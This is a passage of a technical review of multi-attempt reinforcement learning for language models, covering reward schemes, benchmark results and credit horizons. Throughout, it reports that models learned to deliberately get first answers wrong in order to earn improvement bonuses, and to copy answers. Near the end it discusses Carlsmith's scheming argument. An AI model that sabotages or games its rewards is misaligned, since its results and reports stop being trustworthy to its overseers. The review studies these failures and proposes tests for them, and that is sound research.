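The researchers compared the learning curves for four values of $g$:

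- At 0, the reward is the difference between the two scores. The model often lowered its first score, which they describe as deliberate.
- At 0.5, the value they chose, the second answer improved without a collapse in the first.
- At 1, only the second answer counts. The two answers stayed closely tied, and the model did not learn to correct itself.
- At 2, the reward is the sum of both scores, and training became unstable.

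At the chosen value, $g$ = 0.5, the formula still leaves an incentive to get the first answer wrong. Two correct programs earn 0.5, while a wrong one followed by a correct one earns 1. This corresponds to an improvement bonus of $a$ = 3 credited to the whole rollout, well above the limit of 1 at which a correct first answer stops adding to the total.

Even so, first answers improved. The table shows MBPP accuracy for first and second answers. The RL starting point is each base model after supervised training on other programming data. The second-answers-only column shows a version trained with the same reward but on fixed first answers.

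| Model | Base model, three examples in the prompt | RL starting point | Second answers only | CoCoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8, 44.6 | 9.0, 10.2 | 46.4, 48.6 | 45.0, 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6, 27.6 | 10.4, 11.0 | 16.6, 16.4 | 57.2, 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 46.4, 46.0 | 16.6, 20.2 | 36.4, 55.4 | 48.2, 60.4 |

CoCoS had the best second answers for all three models. For Qwen, it repaired a wrong program on 11.0% of all problems and broke a correct one on 1.8%. Scoring programs by the share of tests passed, instead of pass or fail, raised Qwen's second-answer accuracy from 51.2% to 54.2% without changing its first-answer accuracy. On two benchmarks outside the training data, Qwen's accuracy rose between attempts from 29.3% to 32.3% and from 23.0% to 28.9%.

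### Why CoCoS did not ruin the first answer

Copying probably explains this too. A model that always repeats its first program earns 0.5 if the program is correct and 0 if not, so training favors a correct first program despite the penalty. At $g$ = 0, the same model earns 0 either way, so the reward does not favor a correct first program.

The test results suggest that this incentive lasted. After CoCoS training, Qwen's second program was correct 96% of the time when its first was correct, and 20% of the time when its first was wrong. If programs are scored only as pass or fail, the average reward is 0.46 after a correct first program and 0.20 after a wrong one.

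Those averages don't show that another strategy could earn more reward. Most wrong first programs are on problems that are hard for the model, but a program broken on purpose is easy to fix. On a problem the model can already solve, breaking the first program and repairing it would earn twice the reward of answering correctly both times. But a model that nearly always copies would seldom produce that sequence by chance, so training would have few examples of it to reinforce. Ding and colleagues' model had first learned to write two complete solutions in each response, and it found the exploit even though a correct first answer reduced its reward by only 0.25. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

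The CoCoS results don't rule out that training made first answers somewhat worse to gain more from correcting them. Qwen's low accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning understates its ability, since the base model scored 43.8% with three examples in its prompt. CoCoS brought first-answer accuracy to only 45.0%. Comparing CoCoS with the same model trained on single answers would show whether those first answers were weaker than they could have been.

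One of the paper's examples of a successful correction is also hard to interpret. The first program has the right logic but the wrong function name, even though the tests in the prompt contain the right one, and the second program corrects the name. The error may be an ordinary slip, but it is also about the easiest kind for a model to learn to make and then fix, so it would be useful to know how often such corrections occur.

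### One exploit without figures and one prediction

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a model answers a question, the same model argues against that answer in a separate context, and the model then judges the argument and answers again. The reward for a correct final answer doubles when both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, which could train a model to get its first answer wrong deliberately. The paper reports that this exploit appeared in its own codebase, but it doesn't give a rate or identify the reward that produced it.

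The final version of the reward removes the advantage of failing first by also giving 1 for a correct first answer. Excluding the 0.4 for a correct ruling, two correct answers then receive 2, the same as a correct final answer after two wrong ones. Another version the researchers tested did favor failing first. Including the ruling, it gave 1.9 for two correct answers and 2.7 for a correct final answer after two wrong ones. Yet first-answer accuracy was 70.6% under this version and 71.0% under the final one, a difference of one problem in 327. An incentive to fail first therefore does not always produce that behavior, at least within 150 steps of a single run.

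The paper describes three checks:

- First-answer accuracy should not fall below that of other versions at the same training step, and it did not. The paper treats this as a weak check because accuracy rose in every version. An average could also hide deliberate errors on some problems behind progress on others.
- The final answer should not simply repeat the opposing one. It did so 69.3% of the time when training paid only for first answers, and 39% to 42% of the time when training also paid for correct rulings. This check catches a different shortcut, in which the model adopts whatever its opponent proposes.
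- Unreadable answers should be rare. They stayed below 2% in every version except the paper's own SCoRe run on Gemma-2 9B, where about 5% of first attempts were unreadable.

As the paper notes, a model that rejects valid objections would pass all three checks. None of them tests for the behavior Ding and colleagues found, in which a model reasons correctly but then gives a wrong answer.

In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train models to write programs for graphics processors, with up to three attempts and error messages in between. They argue that rewarding the final or best attempt would encourage weak first attempts and heavy reliance on feedback, so their method, PrimeEcho, bases most of the reward on the first attempt.

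When they removed PrimeEcho, the 27-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.5%. That fits their prediction, but 83.5% is still above the 79.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning. The model was trained on single attempts first and then on several, and the comparison does not include its accuracy between the two stages, so it cannot show whether training on several attempts made first attempts worse or only improved them less than it would have with PrimeEcho.

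The incentive to make first attempts worse is also weaker than predicted. Like whole-rollout credit, a reward for the best attempt still favors a correct first attempt, though by less as the model gets better at correcting its mistakes. A reward for improvement, however, can favor an incorrect first attempt.

### Telling sabotage from exploration

A model that probes a problem also accepts a worse first attempt, so probing cannot be distinguished from sabotage by first-attempt accuracy alone. In the earlier programming example, probing lowered the first attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of solving the problem within two attempts from 75% to 93%. This is exploration, because the model gives up some early success for information that helps later. A model that failed its first attempt on purpose would still solve 75% of the problems within two attempts and would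 gain only the bonus.

First attempts can also get worse as a side effect of training. In the CoCoS experiments, one version was trained only on second answers, with the first answers fixed in advance, so training did not reward worse first answers. Qwen's first-answer accuracy still fell from 21.2% to 10.9% on ODEX, a benchmark outside the training data. This version improved by 13.6 points between answers, compared with 5.9 for CoCoS, but its final accuracy was lower, at 24.6% compared with 28.9%.

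The simplest measure is final success, compared with that of a model trained with the same number of attempts but no bonus. Exploration should raise final success. By this standard, the chart model's behavior was almost entirely sabotage.

A sharper test would replace the model's first attempt, and any feedback on it, with those of a model trained on single answers, then let the original model continue. *LatentGym* ran a similar experiment, changing agents partway through a series of games. Final success should fall if the original attempt was a useful probe, from 93% to about 75% in the programming example, and stay the same or rise if it was sabotage.

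A researcher could also hide the feedback. A wrong answer given to learn from the feedback would then lose most of its value, but a model that already knew the right answer could still correct an error it had made on purpose. In CoCoS and in Ding and colleagues' experiments, the model gets no outside feedback between answers, so it can learn little from a deliberate error. The reasoning in the first answer might still help with the second, but the model doesn't have to state a wrong result to get that help.

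Another test is to tell the model that it has only one attempt. Accuracy should recover if the model was giving worse first answers than it could, whether to explore or to collect a bonus, and stay low if it has lost the skill. The test works only if training has taught the model to adjust to the number of attempts. A model that always had two attempts in training might ignore the instruction.

### What each remedy costs

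The table compares the rewards for two sequences, with each attempt marked either right or wrong. It leaves out rewards for format and speed, as well as PrimeEcho's extra bonus for early success. The PrimeEcho figures range from 0 for complete failure to 1 for immediate success, after which its trials stop.

| Reward | Correct first and last | Wrong, then correct | First answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
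| CoCoS, g = 0 | 0 | 1 | Scores fell |
| CoCoS, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Accuracy rose |
| Ding and colleagues, shaped reward | 0.75 | 1 | Deliberate errors |
| Charts, final score and bonus | 1 | 1.1 | Average score 66.7 |
| Charts, final score only | 1 | 1 | Average score 81.8 |
| Charts, final score, half of first score and bonus | 1.5 | 1.1 | Average score 85.0 |
| PrimeEcho | 1 | 0.25 | Accuracy rose |

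Rewarding only final correctness removes the incentive to make the first attempt worse, but it does little to teach revision, as the chart model's copying showed. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after the marker was nearly identical to accuracy before it throughout training.

Rewarding the first answer directly means that sabotaging it lowers the total reward, as long as this reward exceeds any bonus for improving. Adding it restored the chart model's first-attempt scores but made copying even more common.

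PrimeEcho combines the first attempt's score with the best score in the trial:

$$R = \alpha\,s_1 + (1-\alpha)\max_k s_k + \text{bonus for early success}$$

Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.75. Under pass-or-fail scoring and without the last term, this is the same as a cross-attempt discount of 0.25. The probe in the programming example is worthwhile only if the discount is above about 0.53, so PrimeEcho would train the model to make a direct first attempt instead.

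PrimeEcho also updates only the first attempt's tokens, so the later attempts use computation but give the model no direct practice in repair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and offset it with separate repair exercises, built from tasks on which every program in a group had failed. Removing these exercises lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.2%.

A penalty that keeps the first answer close to a reference model's stops training from making that answer worse to gain from correcting it, but it also limits how much the answer can improve, and on small models it can make training collapse. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* reports SCoRe runs on larger models, which give an idea of how much first-answer accuracy is lost. On Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe's first answers averaged 32.9% over nine benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a model trained only on single-answer accuracy, although the SCoRe runs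 varied widely. On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe's first answers were no worse, averaging 55.3% compared with 54.1% for single-answer training.

Ding and colleagues combine such a penalty with a change in credit assignment. In their first stage, the reward updates only the second answer. In the next stage, they drop the penalty and also train the first answer, but only when both answers are correct or both are wrong. The first answer therefore gets no credit when the model makes a deliberate error and then corrects it. Their finished model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.8% without the first stage and 70.7% for the best ordinary method. But the rule also gives no credit for a genuine error that made the second answer better. Bensal and colleagues reward only the reflection, which prevents the same exploit but also gives no credit to a failed first answer that helped the second.

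A reward can prevent sabotage and still allow exploration. Suppose the reward is 1 for solving the problem within two attempts, plus a bonus $w$ if the first attempt succeeds. With any positive $w$, planting an error lowers the expected reward. In the programming example, the direct opening has an expected reward of 0.75 + 0.5$w$ and the probe has 0.93 + 0.3$w$, so the probe is better as long as $w$ is below 0.9.

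## Learning to learn, or only a longer episode

A skeptic could accept every result so far and still reject the name "meta-reinforcement learning", because the schemes may amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with longer episodes. A rollout of several attempts is a string of tokens with rewards at certain points, so it is one long answer. Lin and colleagues apply GRPO to whole trials just as ordinary training applies it to single responses, and a reset only adds text to the context window. Even Beck and colleagues describe a trial as one episode of a larger problem.

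The objection is stronger for language models than for RL². Duan and colleagues had to choose to preserve their network's internal state across resets, whereas a language model reads everything in its context anyway.

Whether multi-attempt training counts as meta-reinforcement learning depends on the tasks, not the algorithm. When several episodes are treated as one larger problem, the hidden state includes the identity of the task, meaning its rewards and how it responds to actions. These hidden variables do not change during a trial, as *ContraBAR* (2023) notes, so what an agent learns in the first episode still holds in the third. Duan and colleagues add that different tasks must require different strategies. Otherwise the agent can ignore its experience, which is the memorization problem again. Multi-attempt training is therefore meta-reinforcement learning only if earlier attempts can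 reveal something fixed that the agent needs to know.

### What is hidden in each scheme

| Setting | Hidden and fixed during a trial | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Minesweeper, Mastermind | The map, the mines, the code | The result of each move |
| Games against an opponent | The opponent's habits | The opponent's moves |
| Programming with feedback | What the tests require, or how fast the code runs | Failed tests, error messages, timings |
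| Repeated searches | Facts the agent has not yet found | Search results |
| Mathematics with a verdict | The correct answer | Being told that an answer is wrong |
| Intrinsic self-correction and reasoning traces | The correct answer | Nothing from outside |

An agent in a maze cannot work out where the exit is just by thinking, whereas a sufficiently capable model could work out the answer to a mathematics problem that way.

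Sokoban is also fully observable, yet LaMer's agent improved with further attempts. The agent did not know in advance which plan would work, and it could learn from a failed attempt where the plan went wrong.

### A model's own uncertainty as the hidden state

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) develops a theory of such cases. In its example, a robot must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a posted map, which is always correct, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. During training, the robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so following the map earns the most reward. In a new zoo, the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain what it means and may misread it. Looking is then the better strategy unless the robot reads at least 95% of new maps correctly.

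Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty with a hidden state. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that the new task is $M$, given that data. Each episode draws a task from this distribution, and the task stays fixed and hidden until the episode ends. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state. If the initial beliefs are right, a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward on new tasks. The best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about $M$.

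In one test of the idea, an agent guessed the label of a picture of clothing until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, either got a new picture right at once or repeated the same wrong label indefinitely. Choosing the next most likely label after each failure worked better on new pictures, although both strategies did equally well on the training pictures.

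A small example shows how much memory helps. Suppose a model assigns accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to answers A, B and C, and a checker gives feedback on each guess.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Try A, then B, then C | 0.7 |
| Best strategy without memory | 1.9 |
| Draw each guess from the model's beliefs | 2.0 |
| Always guess A | No limit, since half the time A is wrong |

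The best strategy without memory draws each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. It still makes nearly three times as many mistakes as elimination.

### Does the argument cover self-correction without feedback?

Elimination works because the checker says when a guess is wrong. Without a checker, the model sees only the problem $x$ and its own first attempt $y_1$. If $M$ now stands for a possible correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

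$$P(M \mid x, y_1) = \frac{P(M \mid x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\sum_{M'} P(M' \mid x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)} = P(M \mid x)$$

The chance of writing $y_1$ depends on the model and the problem, not on which answer is correct, so it cancels and the attempt provides no evidence. In the example, the best second answer is A again, with a 50% chance of being right, compared with 30% for B. If a checker had rejected A, B's chance would have risen to 60%. Taken literally, the theory therefore implies that the model should repeat its first answer, which is the behavior SCoRe was designed to prevent.

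Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, face the same limit. They prove that when the task is fully known, the best policy answers directly and never backtracks. When the task is uncertain, an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a fixed one. With four equally likely answers, a fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one tries them in turn and always succeeds. But the adaptive policy in the proof receives a reward when it reaches the right answer, and they acknowledge that a deployed model gets no such reward. Their training method improved mathematical reasoning and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, but they found no strong correlation between a model's performance and how often it reflected.

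Setlur, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem*, apply the epistemic POMDP to language models by treating each problem as a task with an unknown reward function. They write that the problem reduces to standard reinforcement learning with a larger compute budget if the model gains no information between attempts. They argue that a model can gain information by checking its own work, provided that checking is easier than solving. This difference in difficulty is also central to Setlur and Kumar's explanation of how training on outcomes can produce new reasoning strategies.

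This reply changes the theory, because an ideal Bayesian already knows the result of every calculation and would learn nothing from substituting an answer back into an equation. A real model may have to do the calculation to get the result, and a failed check can then lower its confidence as a verdict on its answer would. The argument therefore covers self-correction without feedback only to the extent that the model's checks are informative, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the e3 experiments, Llama could check its equations in Countdown but rarely checked its multiplication, and a small model trained with SCoRe recognized almost none of its wrong answers.

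Qu and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues as showing that a model *must* solve a meta-reinforcement learning problem to generalize well to new problems with a few attempts. That is too strong for reasoning without feedback, because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, an agent can ignore its uncertainty if one policy is best for every plausible task. Their training method also combines several memoryless policies. It beat PPO on three of four video games, which supports taking uncertainty into account but does not test learning from earlier attempts.

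The memorization problem also makes training difficult. Setlur and colleagues call ambiguity a critical condition for meta-learning but say it is unclear how to introduce it systematically. They suggest using so many training problems that the model cannot memorize them.

### What would show learning within a trial

A success rate that rises with the number of attempts does not by itself show that an agent is learning from earlier ones. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in three attempts 78% of the time without learning anything. The baseline should therefore be an agent that gets the same number of attempts but has no memory of earlier ones.

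Removing the history, or replacing it with one from another task, should also remove the gain. *PARL* (2025) sets up two controls for a prompted agent. One has no history, and the other has random rewards in the history, which tests whether the agent learns from its scores or only benefits from seeing earlier games. Finally, the agent should improve across attempts on kinds of tasks it was not trained on, where it cannot rely on a memorized strategy.

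Models trained over several attempts have passed parts of this test. LaMer beat an ordinarily trained agent that had the same number of attempts and the same kind of memory, although running LaMer without memory would be a cleaner comparison. When the *LatentGym* experiment replaced the history, most of the advantage in its number game came from using a given transcript better. ORBIT's gains on two unseen games are the clearest evidence of transfer in a language model. Outside language models, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* trained with one to six tries per task and could adapt to held-out tasks and use more than six tries.

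In SCoRe, revised solutions improved a majority vote more than independent ones did with the same budget and no outside feedback. This is some evidence that a first attempt can help later ones even without a new observation.

### Prompted models and the cost of remembering failures

Models without such training give weaker results. In *RevengeBench* (2026), prompted agents run experiments on a hidden game-playing program and try to reconstruct it. GPT-5 removed 71.9% of the initial error with the full conversation and 67.2% when the conversation was cleared after each round. For three other models, clearing it lowered the share by 1.1 to 3.3 points. The agents kept their own written notes in both conditions, so the full history added a little to their notes.

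*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory works better than simply trying again. Three models with fixed weights had up to six attempts at each task in WebShop and MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks. All methods shared the same first attempt. After a failure, Reflexion adds a written reflection to the context, DC-Cu rewrites a cheat sheet, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. The researchers adapted DC-Cu and ACE from methods meant to carry lessons from one task to another. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

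| Method | MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without memory | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| DC-Cu | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |

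None of the three methods beat memory-free retry in every column. Reflexion's 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well outside the margin of error, so memory can help. But with GLM-4.7-FlashX on the same tasks, all three methods did worse than memory-free retry. It is also harder for memory to help on MiniWoB, because each attempt uses a new instance of the same kind of task, with different details.

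Bai and colleagues then varied how often a GPT-4o-mini agent saw its reflections. On ALFWorld, it solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when it saw them three-quarters of the time. The first two settings differed on 28 tasks, of which the agent solved 15 only with reflections and 13 only without them. A reflection can help the agent fix a mistake, but it can also commit the agent to a wrong explanation of the failure.

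The researchers' own method, VEX², has a model list several strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them. It beat retrying without memory of earlier attempts in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX were within the margin of error on both benchmarks. A prompt can therefore supply some of the planning across attempts that the training schemes are meant to teach.

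Small models can even learn the opposite of what a failure should teach. An ideal guesser gives a rejected answer a probability of zero. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how six off-the-shelf models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters respond when a tool call $a$ fails. If $C$ is the context before the call and $o$ the error message, the *corrective gain* is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

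A positive value means the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. The value was negative for every model on simulated tool calls and program repair. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. The neutral message still produced 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text in their context. Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. LaMer's agents likewise did best when their memory contained reflections but not the earlier moves.

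Deleting the failure and starting again led to the most repetition, because a model that always picks its most likely action will make the same choice in the same context. Memory-free retry works in *VRL-Bench* only because the agents' attempts vary. Gumaan's test is also limited, because the failed calls were prepared in advance and the models had seldom favored them initially. A model's own mistakes start out more probable, so their probability has less room to rise. The copying effect was also weaker in larger models, and none of the six models tested had been trained over several attempts.

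### Adapting in context or in weights

An agent can also keep updating its weights after deployment, instead of relying on memory alone. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Qwen3.5-9B worked through a series of tasks that shared a fixed environment it could learn about: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory or a database. The model could keep earlier attempts in its context, update its weights with GRPO, or do both.

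The researchers scored each task before the agent had adapted to it, so the results measure transfer to the next task rather than improvement on a retry. The table shows success rates under the selection rule that performed best overall, which keeps only successful attempts.

| Environment | No adaptation | Context only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
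| Apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Keeping successful attempts in context raised the average by 20.6 points, with no weight updates and no training over several attempts. The agent looked up the apps' documentation less and less, which suggests it was reusing what it had found. It also left far fewer tasks unfinished, so some of the gain may come from seeing what a completed attempt looks like. Giving it successful attempts from a different environment would help separate these two explanations.

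Combining GRPO with the context raised the average by only another 2.2 points, and success on the apps fell. But GRPO also changed how the agent used its experience. With context alone, the agent increasingly submitted database fixes without running a query first, but it went back to querying when GRPO was added.

GRPO here rewarded the model for using its history better, but not for exploring to help with later tasks. It compared 16 attempts that all began with the same history and rewarded each only for its own result, so leaving more useful information for the next task did not raise an attempt's reward.

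## How far ahead trained models act

A training scheme's objective and horizon limit how far ahead it can teach a model to act. The objective determines which rewards count towards the total, and the horizon determines which of those rewards are credited to a given token. The horizon can be shorter than one would expect from the objective. Finding out how far ahead the trained model actually acts requires testing its behavior.

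The table compares the objectives and horizons of the main schemes. The last column lists only rewards that arrive after the token's own attempt, block or episode ends.

| Scheme | What the objective counts | Later rewards that reach the token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One answer | None |
| SCoRe, second stage | Both attempts | None |
| CoCoS | The second score minus half the first | The second score |
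| Chung and colleagues | Up to five attempts | Little, unless the value network predicts it |
| CAL-GRPO | Any success within the limit | None |
| Reflection training | Success of the retry | The retry's result, for the reflection only |
| Kevin | Four attempts, discounted | Every later attempt, at 40% per step |
| MURPHY | Programs and their revisions | The best or the average revision |
| µCode and COBALT | All attempts at a problem | None |
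| MRT, as defined | The final answer and each block's progress | The final answer |
| MRT, as trained | The final answer and progress after the cut | The final answer and all later progress |
| AnytimeReasoner | Answers at four budgets | Answers at every later budget |
| LaMer | Three episodes, discounted | Every later episode, at 60% per step |
| MAGE | The last episode's score | Every later improvement, at 60% per step |
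| MR-Search | Every answer in the trial | Every later answer, in full |
| ORBIT | Wins in three episodes | Every later win, in full |

The objectives of SCoRe, CAL-GRPO, µCode and COBALT cover several attempts, but their horizons end with the current attempt. Ildiz and colleagues found that plain per-attempt credit amounts to discounting later attempts, which changes the objective.

A model can also act with a shorter horizon than the one it was trained on. Norman and Clune's RL² agent received credit for the reward from every later pull, yet it never learned to look for a better arm.

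### Why credit stops at the end of a rollout

Could training teach a model to do worse on one problem in order to do better on the next? Suppose the model answers problem $x_1$ with $y_1$, then meets a new problem and earns $R_2$ on it. If an algorithm passed that later reward back to $y_1$, the average effect on the weights would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\big] = 0$$

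The first step holds because the software clears the context and draws the next problem independently of what the model did. The second holds because probabilities sum to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Passing the reward back would therefore add only noise, and ordinary algorithms don't do it. Within a trial, the first step fails because the model can read its first attempt when making its second.

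The two problems are still connected in one way, because the update after $y_1$ changes the weights that the model uses on the next problem. An ordinary policy gradient treats the weights as fixed when it assigns credit, so it never rewards an answer for its effect on later training.

### Episodes that are longer than they look

The next problem is not always independent of the current one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines an agent that can either take a reward of 1 each day or give the next day's agent a reward of 10. An agent that always gives earns 10 a day, and one that always takes earns 1. Will the agent learn to give if the designers treat each day as an episode and reward it for that day alone?

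Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because nothing that happens later affects an update. In ORBIT, a game is the intuitive episode and a trial of three games is the incentivized one.

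With an ordinary policy gradient, the incentivized episode in the giving example is one day, and the agent learns to take. Carlsmith wonders whether days that begin with a gift might reinforce giving, since they bring more reward than the agent expected. On average they do not, because yesterday's choice determined the gift, which adds the same amount to today's reward whichever action the agent picks. For the same reason, an attempt gets no credit for rewards from earlier attempts.

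In next-token prediction, by contrast, training rewards a language model for making its internal calculations at one token useful for predicting later ones, because those calculations also feed into later predictions. This happens even if the designer treats each prediction as a separate episode.

Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, can also favor actions whose reward comes in a later episode. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. Suppose the agent cannot see what it did yesterday and tends to repeat itself. When it gives, it will usually have given the day before too, so its estimate for giving will include gifts that resulted from the previous day's choice. Giving can then look better than taking even when the agent's discount factor is 0.

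### An outer loop that exposes incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how far ahead agents act with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its past self. The algorithm counted only the current round's reward, so the researchers expected the agent to defect. Agents trained with policy gradients did, but those trained with Q-learning sometimes cooperated. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces from the paper, three learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time.

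The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, weights included, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner's updates may optimize reward only one step ahead, but the copying depends on performance at the end of an interval, so it can favor learners whose earlier behavior made later rewards easier to get.

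In one prediction task, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the most accurate prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number. If the second number's variance is greater than 0.25, a learner that keeps making this prediction has a lower total error. Learners didn't do this under ordinary training, but they often did when population-based training was added, even though the measure of error was the same.

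Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training as an outer loop revealed an incentive to change the audience. Recommenders with the outer loop shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further than those without it, and changed the mix of users more for the same accuracy. Recommendations always caused some drift in the simulation by design, so the result is how much drift the outer loop added.

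The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it does not benefit from changes it made earlier. This removed the problem in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. Multi-attempt training, by contrast, keeps the model on one problem so that it can benefit from its earlier actions.

Developers can add an outer loop unintentionally, as Lin and colleagues did when they picked the saved versions of ORBIT that did best in the third episode. That choice favors models that give up early wins for later ones. Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient updates, and choosing among a few saved versions is about the weakest kind of outer loop.

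### Giving models more attempts than they trained with

Several groups have tested models beyond the length of their training trials. For RL², the table gives the small-maze result.

| Scheme | Length in training | Length in testing | Result beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 2 episodes | 5 episodes | No further improvement |
| SCoRe | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | A slight gain, then level |
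| CoCoS | 2 attempts | More than 2 attempts | Further gains |
| COBALT | Up to 3 attempts | 8 attempts | Further gains |
| Kevin | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | Further gains |
| MRT | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens | Lowest regret in the comparison |
| LaMer | 3 episodes | 3 episodes | Not reported |
| ORBIT | 3 episodes | 3 episodes | Not reported |

Qu and colleagues tested MRT at twice its training budget by forcing the model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped. On AIME 2025, MRT had lower regret at every budget up to 32,768 tokens than the base model and the model trained only on outcomes. In the imitation-based version, the regret of the outcome-trained 7-billion-parameter model began to level off and approach the base model's.

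Regret here is one minus the average accuracy over the whole budget, including the part the model trained on, so it may make extrapolation look better than it is. Suppose accuracy averages 35% over the first 16,384 tokens, reaches 40% at that point and stays there. Doubling the budget still lowers regret from 0.65 to 0.625. Accuracy over the second half of the doubled budget would be a cleaner test. Because the model is forced to continue, the test also does not show whether it would continue without being forced.

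The researchers let the version of MRT that rewrites faulty solutions revise repeatedly with only the most recent 2,048 tokens in context, which produced sequences well beyond its training context. In this setup, the 8-billion-parameter model used tokens over 30% more efficiently. Once an early attempt has left the window, the model can use a lesson from it only if it has kept restating that lesson.

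CoCoS training was limited to two attempts to save compute, but Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way kept improving on MBPP when it had more attempts. According to *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, the model broke only a small share of its correct programs, and that share fell with each further attempt.

This evidence is missing for the schemes closest to RL². Jiang and colleagues conclude that LaMer scales better with more episodes, but they report results for at most three episodes. When they made the games harder, they did not lengthen the trials. ORBIT's developers also stopped at three episodes and left longer series to future work.

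A model can keep improving over extra attempts without acting to increase later reward, as long as it uses its history well each time. In the clearest example, COBALT, training gave no attempt credit for what followed, yet the model kept improving for five attempts beyond those it had trained with. Similarly, an agent that always picks the bandit arm with the best record so far will often do better over time, although it never pulls an arm to improve a later choice.

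A better test would offer the agent a sacrifice that helps only in episodes beyond the length of its training trials. For example, an ORBIT agent could find a clue in its third episode that would make later games easy, but taking it would lose the current game. Researchers would tell the agent in some trials that the third episode is the last, and in others that three more will follow. If the agent takes the clue only when more episodes remain, it is acting for rewards further away than any trial in its training allowed. If it always takes the clue, it may just have a habit of exploring, and if it never does, it may have learned to stop exploring in the third episode.

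### Could patience outlast the trial?

Carlsmith draws this distinction in an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith subjectively estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% for future goal-directed systems that are somewhat above human level, understand their situation, and are trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. The estimate was not about any multi-attempt training method.

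Training can produce a goal that extends beyond the period covered by the rewards. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in training. Goals also do not have time limits by default. A person with five minutes to solve a problem may still want it solved after the five minutes are up.

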